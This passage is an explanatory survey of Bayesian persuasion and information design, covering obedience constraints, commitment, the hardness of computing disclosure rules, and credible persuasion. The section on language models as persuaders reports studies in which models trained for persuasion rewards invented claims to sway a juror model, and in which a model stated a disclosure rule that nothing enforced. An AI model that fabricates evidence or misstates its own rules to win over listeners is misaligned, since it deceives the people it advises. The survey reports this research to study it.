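| none (full honesty) | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| a quarter | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| half | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| all | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows what happens without commitment. When the coin flip comes out against recommending a weak student, the adviser would still prefer to write "hire". An employer who expects this ignores every letter.

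In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor faces a judge who thinks that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor's best investigation always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so three times in seven when the defendant is innocent. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that 70% are innocent.

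### Why recommendations are enough

Real letters say more than "hire" or "don't hire", but the extra detail would not help the adviser. Under a rule with three kinds of letter, a glowing letter might leave the employer 90% sure that the student is excellent, a warm one 60% and a cool one 10%. The employer hires after a glowing or a warm letter. If the adviser replaces both with the word "hire", the employer's confidence is between 60% and 90%, so hiring is still the best choice and the same students get jobs.

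The argument works for any number of messages and actions. If an action is best after each of several messages, it is also best for a receiver who knows only that one of them arrived. So a sender can match the payoff from any disclosure rule with a rule whose messages are recommended actions that the receiver follows. Economists call results of this kind revelation principles. But the merged letter gives the employer less useful information if an interview follows, since the difference between glowing and warm might then affect the decision.

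Finding the best rule now means choosing probabilities. Let *p*(θ) be the prior probability of state θ, and let φ(*a* | θ) be the probability of recommending action *a* in that state. The sender's payoff is *s* and the receiver's is *r*. The sender's problem is to maximise

Σ *p*(θ) φ(*a* | θ) *s*(*a*, θ), summed over all states and actions,

subject to the obedience constraints

Σ *p*(θ) φ(*a* | θ) [*r*(*a*, θ) − *r*(*a*′, θ)] ≥ 0, summed over states,

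for every recommended action *a* and every alternative *a*′. The probabilities in each state must also be non-negative and add up to 1. This is a linear program, because the unknown probabilities enter only as weighted sums, and standard software can solve it unless there are too many states to list.

The obedience constraint is the same as in Chicken, except that states of the world replace Colin's actions. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, treat the two settings as special cases of one problem, in which a designer who knows more than the players can advise any number of them.

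For the letter, let *e* and *w* be the probabilities of recommending an excellent student and a weak one. The adviser maximises *e*/3 + 2*w*/3 subject to *e*/3 − 2*w*/3 ≥ 0. (The constraint for "don't hire" holds easily.) Raising *e* helps the adviser and loosens the constraint, so the adviser sets *e* = 1 and then raises *w* to 1/2, the most the constraint allows.

### The same answer as a picture

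Kamenica and Gentzkow also solve the problem with a graph. The horizontal axis shows the employer's belief that the student is excellent, and the vertical axis shows the adviser's payoff at that belief. The graph is flat at 0 for beliefs below 1/2, then jumps to 1 and stays there.

A disclosure rule splits the prior into several posteriors. Their average, weighted by how often each occurs, must equal the prior, and Bayes' rule imposes no other restriction. Full honesty splits the prior of 1/3 into beliefs of 0 and 1. The adviser's expected payoff is the height at the prior of the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which is 1/3. The best rule splits the prior into 0 and 1/2. The line from (0, 0) to (1/2, 1) is steeper, so the expected payoff rises to 2/3.

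The highest payoff the sender can get at each prior forms a curve called the concave closure, the lowest curve that never dips below the original graph or bends upwards. In the letter example, it rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the prior goes from 0 to 1/2, then stays flat. The sender gains from persuasion wherever this curve lies above the original graph. An adviser gains nothing if at least half of the students are excellent, because the employer already hires them all.

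The think tank from the previous section shows what commitment adds. Under cheap talk it averaged 1, because the lawmaker followed "reform 2" only half the time. If it binds itself to the same mix of messages, the lawmaker can follow the advice every time, and the think tank gets 5/3. (Binding itself to tell the truth would bring it only 1.5.)

### Advice that is right to follow and worth nothing

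The employer is right to follow the adviser's letters, but gets 0 per student with or without them. Obedience only requires that following a recommendation, once it has arrived, be at least as good as ignoring it. The value of the advice to the employer depends on how the employer would have done with no letters or with a different rule. The adviser has an incentive to recommend more weak students until the employer is only just willing to follow the recommendations, and at that point the employer gains nothing from them.

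The judge also gains nothing from the investigation. Without it, acquitting everyone would be the right verdict 70% of the time. With it, the judge acquits 40% of defendants, always correctly, and convicts 60%, correctly half the time, which gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/2, or 70% again. Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same pattern in trade. A car seller who controls how much a test drive reveals will leave each buyer only just willing to buy and capture the buyer's entire gain.

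A receiver with more options may gain a little from the advice. In Dughmi's second example, a company will hire one of an adviser's many students. Each student is equally likely to be weak (worth 0), a short-term achiever (worth slightly more than 1) or a long-term achiever (worth 2). The adviser, who is up for tenure soon, benefits only if the company hires a short-term achiever, and so recommends one whenever possible. The company should follow the recommendation, because the recommended student is worth slightly more than an average one. But with honest advice, the company could almost always have hired a student worth 2.

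A receiver who updates correctly cannot lose by listening because, as *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) explains, they can always ignore the message and do what they would have done anyway. The paper proves the same for receivers with one kind of biased belief. The guarantee holds only if the receiver's prior is right. Suppose the employer wrongly thinks that 40% of students are excellent. The employer will still follow an adviser who openly recommends two thirds of the weak students, since 0.4 − 0.6 × 2/3 = 0. If the true share is one third, the employer loses 1/9 per student while expecting to break even.

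An error in the other direction hurts the adviser. If the employer thinks that only a quarter of students are excellent, also recommending half of the weak ones leaves the employer only 40% sure that a recommended student is excellent, so nobody gets hired. *Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) shows how a designer who doesn't know the receiver's prior can learn it from repeated dealings. An employer who obeys when the adviser recommends half of the weak students must think that at least a third are excellent, and the adviser can narrow the range of possible priors by varying the rule. Because the receiver might misbehave on purpose to distort what the designer learns, the method waits before using what each action revealed. The delay makes deception unattractive to a receiver who cares more about the present than the future. One of the paper's examples is a language-model platform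 that charges by the amount of text and always wants the user to continue.

Receivers can protect themselves by doing their own research. Bergemann and Morris describe a firm deciding whether to invest when good and bad conditions are equally likely. Suppose investing gains the firm 0.55 in good conditions and loses it 1 in bad ones. A government that wants investment whatever the conditions can get the firm to invest 55% of the time when conditions are bad. If the firm's own research is right 70% of the time, and the government knows what the research found, that share falls to 46.5%. At 90% accuracy, it falls to 15.5%. Weak research doesn't help. At 60% accuracy, the firm would never invest based on its research alone, so the government loses no influence.

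The adviser's rule also helps the students, raising an excellent student's chance of a job from 0 without letters to 1, and a weak student's from 0 to 1/2. But if employers hired everyone by default, any letter that changed their decisions would leave some students without a job. In *Persuasion and Welfare*, Doval and Smolin (2021) work out in general when some disclosure policy can make a whole population better off than no information, with applications that include credit ratings.

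### When the best rule reveals everything or nothing

A sender who always wants the same thing as the receiver does best with a rule that reveals everything. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, the sender's best rule is to reveal nothing, because any message that improved the receiver's decision would hurt the sender.

Many senders fall between these extremes, and the size of the disagreement is a poor guide to how much they will reveal. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a lobbyist who may fund a study for a politician. The politician wants the policy that is best for society, and the lobbyist wants something more extreme. When the best policy shifts by 1, the lobbyist's preferred policy shifts by only α, a number between 0 and 1. If the politician learns of the shift, policy moves 1 − α further than the lobbyist would like. If not, policy stays where it is, although the lobbyist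 would like it to move by α. The lobbyist should therefore fund a fully revealing study when α is above 1/2 and no study when it is below, regardless of how extreme the lobbyist's favourite policy is.

The same reasoning applies to Crawford and Sobel's analyst, whose expected loss is the client's loss plus the square of the bias. No disclosure rule changes the squared bias, so the analyst's best rule is full disclosure, however large the bias. Commitment can therefore help receivers a great deal, but the employer gains nothing from it because the letter-writer wants the same action in every state.

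### What would hold the sender to the rule

Bergemann and Morris concede that the commitment assumption "may be problematic in many settings", but consider it a useful benchmark. Defenders of the assumption point to several ways a sender might be bound in practice.

Since *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), American prosecutors have had to disclose important evidence that favours the accused, and they already have an incentive to disclose evidence against the accused. Major medical journals refuse to consider a randomised trial unless the researchers publicly registered it before enrolling anyone. To work, such arrangements must reveal every result, including those from unannounced tests. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) shows that a sender who commits to one experiment but can secretly run more and report selectively may be unable to get the full benefit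 of commitment.

Dughmi notes that a sender who expects to play many times has a reason to protect a reputation for credibility. For the letter-writer, the future value of being believed would have to exceed the gain of 1 from a single false recommendation. Employers would also have to notice cheating, and one weak hire doesn't prove it, since the promised rule makes half of all hires weak. More feedback isn't always better. According to *Persuasion for the long run*, keeping a sender credible through fully public feedback often involves punishments that lower payoffs, while coarse summary statistics of past accuracy can keep the sender credible without that loss.

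A firm that runs an automated disclosure system will often have a service agreement with its users. To replace commitment, the agreement would have to specify how often the system may recommend a bad option, because no single message breaks the adviser's rule. It would also need a penalty larger than the gain from cheating, and records that would let a court determine how good the options were.

*Published source code.* Dughmi suggests that a sender could publish the program that generates its messages. Users would then need to know that the sender runs this program, on the true data. The adviser's best rule also depends on a coin toss, so an adviser with correct code could rerun it until it printed "hire". A blog post from the London School of Economics (LSE) describes a similar problem with computerised lotteries, where an expert can confirm that the code calls for a random draw but cannot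 reproduce the draw to check that the right person won.

*Audits.* Dughmi also proposes statistical tests of whether the sender has kept to the rule, but these can require a lot of data. If the adviser promises to recommend half of the weak students but recommends 60%, the share of excellent students among those hired falls only from 50% to 45.5%. The employer loses 1/15 per student by following the recommendations. To have an 80% chance of detecting this deviation with a standard test at the 5% level, the employer would need to know how about 750 hires turned out. Few employers hire that many students from one adviser, though an auditor could pool the records of many employers.

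### Language models as persuaders

Language-model advisers usually see the relevant facts before they speak and cannot bind themselves to a rule that outsiders can verify. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore chose cheap talk as their benchmark. Several other groups have nevertheless used Bayesian persuasion to test models.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, had models argue for a claim to another model, which stated its position on a seven-point scale. The best persuader, DeepSeek-R1, shifted a small Llama model by 0.23 points in one round and 1.27 over three. The effect depended much on the listener, since DeepSeek-R1 shifted a Mistral model by 1.48 points in a single round. These shifts measure influence and do not show whether the listener made better decisions.

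In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the persuader states its disclosure rule during the conversation. For example, a car seller might tell the buyer to assume that the seller lies about a bad car 80% of the time. When GPT-5 was given the priors and payoffs and spelled out the calculation, the listeners, also language models, accepted 98% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple appeal. But a stated rule is itself cheap talk unless something enforces it, and nothing held the persuader to the 80% figure, which the researchers' method had picked to make acceptance as likely as possible.

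The theory also requires that the rule actually produce the message, and training can undermine that. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small models to play prosecutors in cases from historical London trials, rewarding them almost entirely for raising a juror model's belief in guilt. When the juror model was hard to convince, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, found that large models acting as listeners roughly follow Bayes' rule when they weigh evidence from the same trials, while small ones follow it less closely.

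Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *How Far Can an Agent Push*, tested the obedience threshold directly in a competition whose players included both AI agents and humans. Their automated sellers recommended every good unit and a randomly assigned share of the bad ones, over 20 rounds per game. If a unit is good with probability *p*, a good unit is worth *v* to the buyer, a bad one is worth nothing and the price is *c*, buyers should obey as long as the share of bad units recommended is no more than

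*p*/(1 − *p*) × (*v*/*c* − 1).

With the letter's numbers (*p* = 1/3, *v* = 2, *c* = 1), this gives the familiar 1/2.

In games where buyers should have obeyed even a seller who recommended everything, recommending everything raised sales from 61% to 81% of the maximum, about half the increase that perfectly Bayesian buyers would have produced. In games where buyers should have stopped listening to such a seller, it lowered sales by about 7 percentage points. The threshold correctly predicted the direction of the effect in both cases, but buyers responded less sharply than the theory predicts. Buyers also learned during the game. Their purchases from sellers who recommended everything fell more over time than their purchases from honest sellers, even though no seller had promised to follow any rule.

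## Computing what to disclose, to one listener or to many

The linear program behind the adviser's letter is small enough to solve by hand, with two states and two actions. If the adviser instead has 20 students, each of whom may be any of three types, and a company will hire one of them, there are 3²⁰ states, or about 3.5 billion. Each extra student triples the number of states, and the program has a variable for every recommendation in every state.

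Computer scientists therefore look for methods that run in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Where no such method exists, a designer has to accept a rule that is worse than the best one or that listeners have some reason to disobey.

### One receiver with many options

Dughmi and Xu (2015), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, found a polynomial-time method for computing what to disclose when the options are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each option's type is drawn separately with the same probabilities. Their example resembles the company's choice among weak, short-term and long-term achievers, but the options are two stocks. Each stock is equally likely to be low, moderate or high. A low stock returns 0 to the investor, a moderate one returns 1 + ε, where ε is small, and a high one returns 2. The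 financial adviser, who knows the types, wants the investor to buy a moderate stock.

The adviser's best rule is to recommend the moderate stock if there is exactly one, and otherwise to recommend one at random. The investor then buys a moderate stock five times in nine, compared with one time in three if the adviser reveals everything or nothing.

Dughmi and Xu prove that the adviser loses nothing by treating interchangeable options alike. The problem then depends only on how often a recommended stock is of each type, and how often an unrecommended one is. With three types, that makes six numbers, however many stocks the adviser covers. In the two-stock example, the recommended stock is moderate with probability 5/9, and low or high with probability 2/9 each. The other stock is moderate with probability 1/9, and low or high with probability 4/9 each. The investor expects 1 + 5ε/9 from obeying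 and 1 + ε/9 from buying the other stock, so obeying is better.

The remaining difficulty is knowing which sets of numbers some rule could produce. Dughmi and Xu treat each option as a bidder in an auction, and recommending an option as selling that bidder the only item. The economist K. C. Border had already worked out which winning probabilities an auction can give to each type of bidder. For example, the probability that a moderate bidder wins can't exceed the probability that at least one turns up. With two bidders, each moderate with probability 1/3, that limit is 1 − (2/3)², or 5/9. A computer can check such limits quickly, so it can also find the best rule quickly.

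A cruder rule does almost as well. The adviser marks every moderate stock and, at random, a quarter of the others. A marked stock is moderate two-thirds of the time, and at least one stock is marked three-quarters of the time, so the investor buys a moderate stock half the time. Dughmi and Xu show that when payoffs are not negative, rules of this kind achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible payoff. Two analysts who each knew only one of the stocks could run this rule without talking to each other.

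If the options are independent but not identical, computing the sender's best expected payoff is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle. Most computer scientists think that counting them is harder than finding one. The link with auctions no longer holds because the listener follows a recommendation only if the recommended option seems at least as good as every other option, and the prospects of an unrecommended stock now depend on which stock the adviser recommended.

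The result concerns only the value of the best rule. A program might still be able to issue the right recommendation in each case without calculating that value, as in some auctions. Dughmi lists whether this is possible for persuasion as an open question.

The computation gets harder with other kinds of option. Fujii and Sakaue (2021), in *Algorithmic Bayesian persuasion with combinatorial actions*, study receivers who choose among combinations, such as the roads that make up a route. In some of these problems, guaranteeing even a fixed fraction of the best payoff is NP-hard. *Algorithmic Information Design for Searchers with Uncertain Alternatives* (2026) finds that the standard finite linear program does not apply directly when the receiver searches through alternatives one at a time.

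### Obedience within a margin

A sender often has no formula for the prior, only a stock of past cases. Dughmi and Xu give a method that works for any prior, as long as the sender can draw cases from it at random:

1. Draw a large sample of cases.
2. Put the true case among them.
3. Solve the linear program as if these were the only possible cases, but let each recommendation fall short of the receiver's best action by up to ε.
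4. Give the recommendation that the solution assigns to the true case.

The sender's payoff is then within ε of what the best fully obedient rule would give, and the receiver loses at most ε on average by following any recommendation. The sample size doesn't depend on the number of states. It can still be huge: with ten options, payoffs between −1 and 1, and ε = 0.1, the formula in the proof gives about 1.5 billion cases. (Fewer might do in practice.)

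Dughmi and Xu use an example to show why the sender can't insist on full obedience. A city wants commuters to walk whatever the weather. In rain, a commuter gets 1 from driving and 0.999 from walking. In sunshine, walking gives 1 and driving gives 0. If it always rains, a commuter should ignore any advice to walk. If the sun shines on one day in 501, a commuter who can't tell which day it will be should follow advice to walk every day.

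Even in the sunnier climate, a city with records of 100 days would see no sunshine 82% of the time, so it often can't tell which climate it is in. It risks either recommending walking when commuters should disobey or, by not recommending it, giving up everything it wanted. More records don't solve the problem, because it would recur if sunny days were even rarer. But a commuter who wrongly walks loses only 0.001, so tolerating a small loss is enough.

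That tolerance has to come from the receiver, who may know the prior better than the sender does and has no selfish reason to accept even a small loss. A receiver might accept it because checking the advice would take effort worth more than ε, but the losses add up over a thousand recommendations a year.

In the letter example, if the employer tolerates an expected loss of 0.05 per hire, the adviser can recommend 55% of the weak students instead of 50%, which raises the adviser's payoff from 0.667 to 0.702. If the adviser recommends 55% and the employer doesn't tolerate the loss, nobody gets hired and the adviser's payoff is 0.

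Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response*, plan for the opposite risk, that the receiver may choose any action that is nearly best. An adviser guarding against an employer with the same margin of 0.05 should recommend only about 45% of the weak students, for a payoff of 0.635. In general, this caution makes the problem harder. Considering only rules whose messages are recommendations is no longer enough, and no polynomial-time method finds the exact optimum unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Yang and Zhang give exact methods for problems with few states or few actions.

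The sender may also not know the receiver's type, meaning what the receiver wants. Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2022), in *Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design*, note that guaranteeing the sender any fixed fraction of the best payoff is then NP-hard, even when the probability of each type is known. They show that this difficulty disappears if the sender first offers a menu of disclosure rules, one for each type, and lets the receiver choose. A linear program of manageable size finds the best menu in which each type does best by choosing the rule meant for it.

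*Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) considers receivers who have private information. It leaves open whether a polynomial-time method exists without a menu, even when these receivers have only two actions.

### Speaking in public or in private

With several receivers, the sender can make one public announcement or send each a private message. A public announcement can be enough to help everyone. In Dughmi's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player who cooperates gets an extra payoff θ, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between −3 and 3. Cooperating is best for both players if they expect θ to be at least 1.

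With no information, the players expect θ to be 0 and defect. If they learn θ exactly, they cooperate a third of the time. If the designer announces only whether θ is above −1, they expect θ to be exactly 1 when they hear "above" and so cooperate, which happens two thirds of the time. Their combined payoff averages −8 with no information, −4.67 with full information and −2.67 with the vague announcement.

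Private messages let a sender make the receivers act differently from one another. Suppose the adviser's student applies to two foundations for a fellowship, and each foundation has the same prior and payoffs as the employer (1 for an excellent student, −1 for a weak one). The adviser gets 1 if at least one of them pays. With a public letter, the adviser can do no better than the rule from the single-employer case, and both foundations fund the student two thirds of the time. With private letters, the adviser can use this lottery:

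| Student | Foundation A reads | Foundation B reads | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | "fund" | "fund" | 1/3 |
| weak | "fund" | "don't fund" | 1/3 |
| weak | "don't fund" | "fund" | 1/3 |

A foundation that reads "fund" is 50% sure the student is excellent, as with the public letter, so it is willing to pay. But now every student gets a fellowship, and the adviser's payoff rises from 2/3 to 1.

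Bergemann and Morris call such a lottery a Bayes correlated equilibrium. It assigns a probability *x*(θ, *a*) to each combination of a state θ and a list *a* of recommendations, one per player. The probabilities of the states must match the prior, and every player *i* must be willing to obey. For each recommendation *aᵢ* and alternative *aᵢ*′, this means

Σ *x*(θ, *aᵢ*, *a*₋ᵢ) × [*uᵢ*(θ, *aᵢ*, *a*₋ᵢ) − *uᵢ*(θ, *aᵢ*′, *a*₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

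where *a*₋ᵢ stands for the other players' recommendations and the sum runs over these and the states. Chicken is the case with one state, and the letter is the case with one player. Foundation A's condition after reading "fund" is 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 0, so it only just holds.

As in Chicken, the messages have to stay private, but the foundations would gain by comparing their letters. Two "fund" letters would prove that the student is excellent, and a mismatch would prove that the student is not. Each foundation's average payoff would then rise from 0 to 1/3, while the adviser's would fall to 1/3, half of what a public letter would have brought.

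How much a sender gains from privacy depends on the sender's goal. An adviser who needed both fellowships would use the public letter, and one who wanted as many fellowships as possible would average 4/3 with either public or private letters. *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016) gives an example with 99 foundations in which one student in a hundred is excellent. Private letters can get every student at least one fellowship, but a public letter does this only 2% of the time.

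Private messages can also benefit the listeners. Dughmi describes three parallel roads. One is closed, one always takes an hour, and one takes an hour if everybody uses it but half an hour if half the drivers do. If drivers know which road is which, they all take the third and spend an hour on it. If a navigation service directs half of them to each open road without saying which kind it is, the average falls to 45 minutes. Each driver obeys because each of the other two roads has a 50% chance of being closed.

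### What a computer can find for each channel

Most of the algorithmic work on several receivers assumes that each has two actions and a payoff that doesn't depend on what the others do. This describes the foundations but not the drivers. Dughmi and Xu point out that in such a setting, following a private recommendation is best whatever the other receivers do, so no receiver has to believe that the others will follow theirs.

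If the sender just wants to persuade as many receivers as possible and can message each one privately, it can solve the letter problem separately for each receiver. When everyone must see the same public message, guaranteeing any fixed fraction of the best result is NP-hard.

Dughmi and Xu's proof uses a network in which each person is a receiver and each state names one person. A receiver who accepts gains 1/2 if the state names them, loses 1 if it names a neighbour, and loses a tiny amount otherwise. For two neighbours to accept the same public message, each would have to think their own name at least twice as likely as the other's, which can't be true of both. Two neighbours therefore never both accept, so a sender who could persuade nearly as many people as possible could also find large groups in which no two people are neighbours, which is a classic hard problem.

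Sometimes each additional receiver is worth less to the sender than the one before, for example, when the adviser needs only one fellowship. The table shows what polynomial-time methods can guarantee.

| Sender's aim | Private messages | Public message |
|---|---|---|
| as many receivers as possible | best rule | no fixed fraction of the best |
| diminishing returns, many states | about 63% of the best | no fixed fraction of the best |
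| diminishing returns, two states | about 63% of the best | best rule |

No polynomial-time algorithm can improve on the 63% in general unless P = NP. *Computational Aspects of Private Bayesian Persuasion* (2016) proved this limit for two states, where the sender can reach 63% by drawing each receiver's recommendation independently. With independent draws, the adviser would get a weak student at least one fellowship three times in four, for a payoff of 5/6.

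The bottom right entry comes from Xu (2019), *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities*, and holds for any small, fixed number of states. For each receiver, a straight cut through the space of possible beliefs separates those that lead the receiver to accept from those that lead the receiver to refuse. With three states, that space is a triangle, and the cuts for 100 receivers divide it into at most 5,051 regions. There are therefore at most about 5,000 different groups of receivers that a public message could persuade, out of 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable ones, and a computer can check all 5,000.

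Xu also shows that public persuasion becomes easier when obedience is relaxed so that receivers tolerate a small loss. If the sender has diminishing returns that don't depend on the state, it can then get as close to the best payoff as desired in polynomial time. *Public Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) extends a similar guarantee to receivers with more than two actions, but in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power but much more slowly than an exponential.

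Another relaxation applies when receivers decide once whether to adopt an app and then follow its every recommendation. They only need to do better on average than they would by ignoring it, so good recommendations can make up for bad ones. *Bayesian Persuasion with Sequential Games* (2019) finds that this relaxation makes a two-receiver problem solvable in polynomial time. But a receiver who can stop to consider a particular recommendation may still want to reject it.

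Results from 2025 mostly extend these findings to new settings. *Persuading Stable Matching* (2025) adapts Xu's few-states method to matching markets, where participants have more than two actions and affect one another. The adapted method requires a mild technical condition, and private persuasion in these markets remains hard even with few states. In *Persuading Agents in Opinion Formation Games* (2025), the sender tries to move the opinions of *n* people who influence each other. A simple method that concentrates on one person guarantees 1/*n* of the best result, and doing substantially better is NP-hard.

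### Receivers who act together

Obedience normally means that no single receiver gains by disobeying. Shaki, Gan and Kraus (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Externalities*, study receivers who can disobey as a group and show that recommendations alone may not be enough in that case.

In their example, two players face two equally likely states. The designer wants both to choose the first of three actions, which gives each a payoff of 1. If one player chooses the second action and the other chooses the third, the state determines which of them gets 10 and which gets 0. Every other combination gives both players −1.

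If the designer only recommends the first action, each player expects 5 from switching together, so they both switch. If the designer also reveals the state, the player who would get 0 from switching refuses to switch, and both players follow the recommendation.

Shaki and colleagues show that the designer's messages need only contain the recommendations and enough information to explain why each possible group would fail to agree to disobey. A linear program finds the best rule in polynomial time if the players fall into a few types and only a small, fixed number can disobey together, but the problem is NP-hard if larger groups can.

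### Announcing one rule and using another

When players affect each other, information should be easiest to design in two-player zero-sum games, because a computer can quickly find how both will play after hearing a public message. *Honest signaling in zero-sum games is hard; and lying is even harder!* (Rubinstein, 2019) studies such games with a third party, Sam, who wants Alice to beat Bob. Only Sam knows the payoffs, and he speaks to both players at once.

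Sam may want to hide some facts and reveal others. Suppose Alice gets 1 if she and Bob both choose left in one state or both choose right in the other, and 0 otherwise. If Sam reveals the state, Bob avoids the losing choice and Alice gets 0. If Sam says nothing, Alice can average 1/4 by choosing at random. But if Alice only had to match the state, whatever Bob did, Sam should reveal it. In a game with many facts, Sam has to work out which ones to disclose.

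Rubinstein proves that this search is hard even if Sam only wants a result within some fixed distance of the best. The time needed grows roughly like *n* to the power log *n*, where *n* is the size of the game. For *n* = 1,000, that is around 10³⁰ steps, compared with a billion for a method that takes *n*³. The proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve. An earlier algorithm runs in about this time, so the bound can't be much higher.

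These results assume that Sam uses the rule he announces. Rubinstein lets him announce one rule and secretly use another, while Alice and Bob interpret his messages by the announced rule. With payoffs between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard for Sam to find a pair of rules that gets within 1 − 2⁻ⁿ of the best result, even though that is barely better than no guarantee.

In the proof, Bob has a safe action. In almost every case, Alice gets 1 if he abandons it and 0 if he doesn't. But with probability 2⁻ⁿ, the players are in a different game, which Rubinstein builds from a logic puzzle. Sam promises to send Bob a helpful hint in the rare game and a special symbol otherwise, but sends a hint every time. Bob thinks he is in the rare game, abandons the safe action, and almost always loses.

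Sam's lie is hard to design because it works only if the hint would have been worth following in the rare game, and Sam can construct such a hint only by solving the puzzle. If the puzzle has no solution, no hint will tempt Bob.

Bob is also very trusting. If *n* = 20, he should expect a hint about once in a million games. If he had thought there was even a 1 in 1,000 chance that Sam sends a hint every time, the first hint would have made him over 99.9% sure of it. Rubinstein acknowledges that the model requires the players to believe a dishonest Sam, and expects that they would eventually stop believing him if the game were repeated.

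### Whether hardness protects the listener

Theorems showing that manipulation can be hard to compute offer listeners little protection. They concern only the worst case, so a particular sender's problem may be easy, and a sender can do harm without finding the best possible lie.

Rubinstein gives the example of a mechanic who promises to report any fault found in an hour's inspection, but secretly favours the seller and calls every car excellent. The letter-writing adviser could do the same by promising full honesty and then recommending everyone, and neither lie takes any computation. If the employer believed the promise, the adviser would get 1 per student and the employer would lose 1/3. The best rule that the adviser actually keeps gives the adviser 2/3.

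Computational hardness can hurt listeners even when the designer wants to help them. *Hardness Results for Signaling in Bayesian Zero-Sum and Network Routing Games* (2015) considers a planner who wants to reduce drivers' average delay with public announcements, on roads where delay rises linearly with traffic. Guaranteeing an average delay less than 4/3 of the best achievable is NP-hard. Dughmi notes that telling drivers everything already guarantees a delay of at most 4/3 of the best, so the planner may as well do that, although a better rule might have saved drivers time.

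A sender who can report only true facts may also face a hard search, which a sender who can invent facts does not need. In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024), the sender chooses which facts to report, and the listener updates on them without considering why the sender chose them. Deciding whether any selection would make the listener confident enough of a given claim is NP-complete, so it is hard in general, although checking a proposed selection is easy.

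## When the listener cannot check the promised rule

The adviser's best rule, which recommends every excellent student and half of the weak ones, works only if employers think the adviser follows it. Rubinstein's Sam profited from announcing one rule and using another, but his listeners believed whatever he announced. A warier employer would ask whether the adviser could break the promised rule without consequence, and whether the adviser would gain by doing so. The answer depends on what the employer can still observe or enforce.

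### Counting the messages

Many universities publish how many students get each grade, but outsiders can't see how teachers assign the grades. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) study receivers who, like these outsiders, know how often the sender uses each message but not how the sender assigns messages to cases. A university that promised A's to a fifth of its students can't secretly give everyone an A, but it could give the A's to the wrong students. Lin and Liu call a disclosure rule credible if the sender cannot gain, given how the receiver responds, by switching to another rule that uses each message just as often.

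Among 300 students, the adviser's rule produces 200 recommendations. If the adviser recommended 60% of the weak students instead of 50%, there would be 220, and an employer could notice by counting, without having to track how the hires turned out. (Chance variation in the number of excellent students blurs the count, but matters less in a large population.)

The adviser could still cheat without changing the count, by taking a letter from an excellent student and giving it to a weak one. But the adviser gets 1 for every hire, so it gains nothing from the swap and the rule is credible. Lin and Liu prove that every rule is credible when the sender cares only about what the receiver does. The think tank that advised the lawmaker is another sender of this kind. If it advised on many reforms and published its tally, it could do as well as it would with full commitment.

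This kind of credibility can be fragile, because the adviser has no reason to avoid swaps either. If the adviser swapped all 100 excellent students for the 100 weak ones without letters, the adviser would still get 200, but employers would hire 200 weak students. A small gift from a weak student's parents could be enough to persuade the adviser to make a swap.

Lin and Liu's used-car seller has a much stronger motive to cheat. Of every 100 cars, 30 are good and 70 are bad. At the going price, a buyer gains 1 from a good car and loses 1 on a bad one. The seller gets 2 for any car sold and values an unsold car at 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad. With full commitment, the seller would give a pass to all 30 good cars and 30 of the bad ones, sell all 60 and get 120. But the seller could pass 60 bad cars and keep the good ones. Buyers would see the same number of passes, and the seller would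 get 150.

Buyers who foresee this ignore the grades and buy nothing. No other rule would help the seller, not even full honesty. If buyers bought after one message and refused after another, the seller could always swap a good car in the first group for a bad one.

In a third example, a school gets 2 for placing an able student and 1 for placing a weak one. It would lose by swapping them, so its best rule is credible. The three senders differ only in how much they gain when the receiver accepts a good case or a bad one:

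| Sender | Gain if receiver accepts a good case | Gain if receiver accepts a bad case | Effect of one swap | Credible rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School | 2 | 1 | −1 | including the sender's best rule |
| Letter-writer | 1 | 1 | 0 | all |
| Car seller | 1 | 2 | +1 | only uninformative ones |

With more than two messages, a sender might rearrange cases in a longer cycle. Lin and Liu's main theorem says that an outcome survives if the receiver is willing to obey every recommendation and no such cycle benefits the sender. Formally, for any list of states and actions (θ₁, *a*₁), …, (θₙ, *a*ₙ) that occur together under the rule,

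Σ *s*(θᵢ, *a*ᵢ) ≥ Σ *s*(θᵢ, *a*ᵢ₊₁),

where *s* is the sender's payoff and *a*ₙ₊₁ means *a*₁. The right side is what the sender would get if each case received the next case's action.

Clients benefit from this condition because it makes full honesty credible for Crawford and Sobel's analyst, however large the bias. Clients can see the distribution of reports, so they would notice if the analyst added 0.12 to every report. The analyst could avoid detection only by swapping reports, such as reporting 0.3 when a share is worth 0.5, and 0.5 when a share is worth 0.3. If clients believe the reports, this swap raises the analyst's combined loss on the two shares from 0.0288 to 0.1088.

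Even when incentives are aligned, the sender's best rule may not be credible. That rule may need two vague messages, each covering some good and some bad cases. A sender who gains more from a higher action in good cases could then move good cases to the message that prompts the higher action, and bad cases to the other, without changing how often each message is sent.

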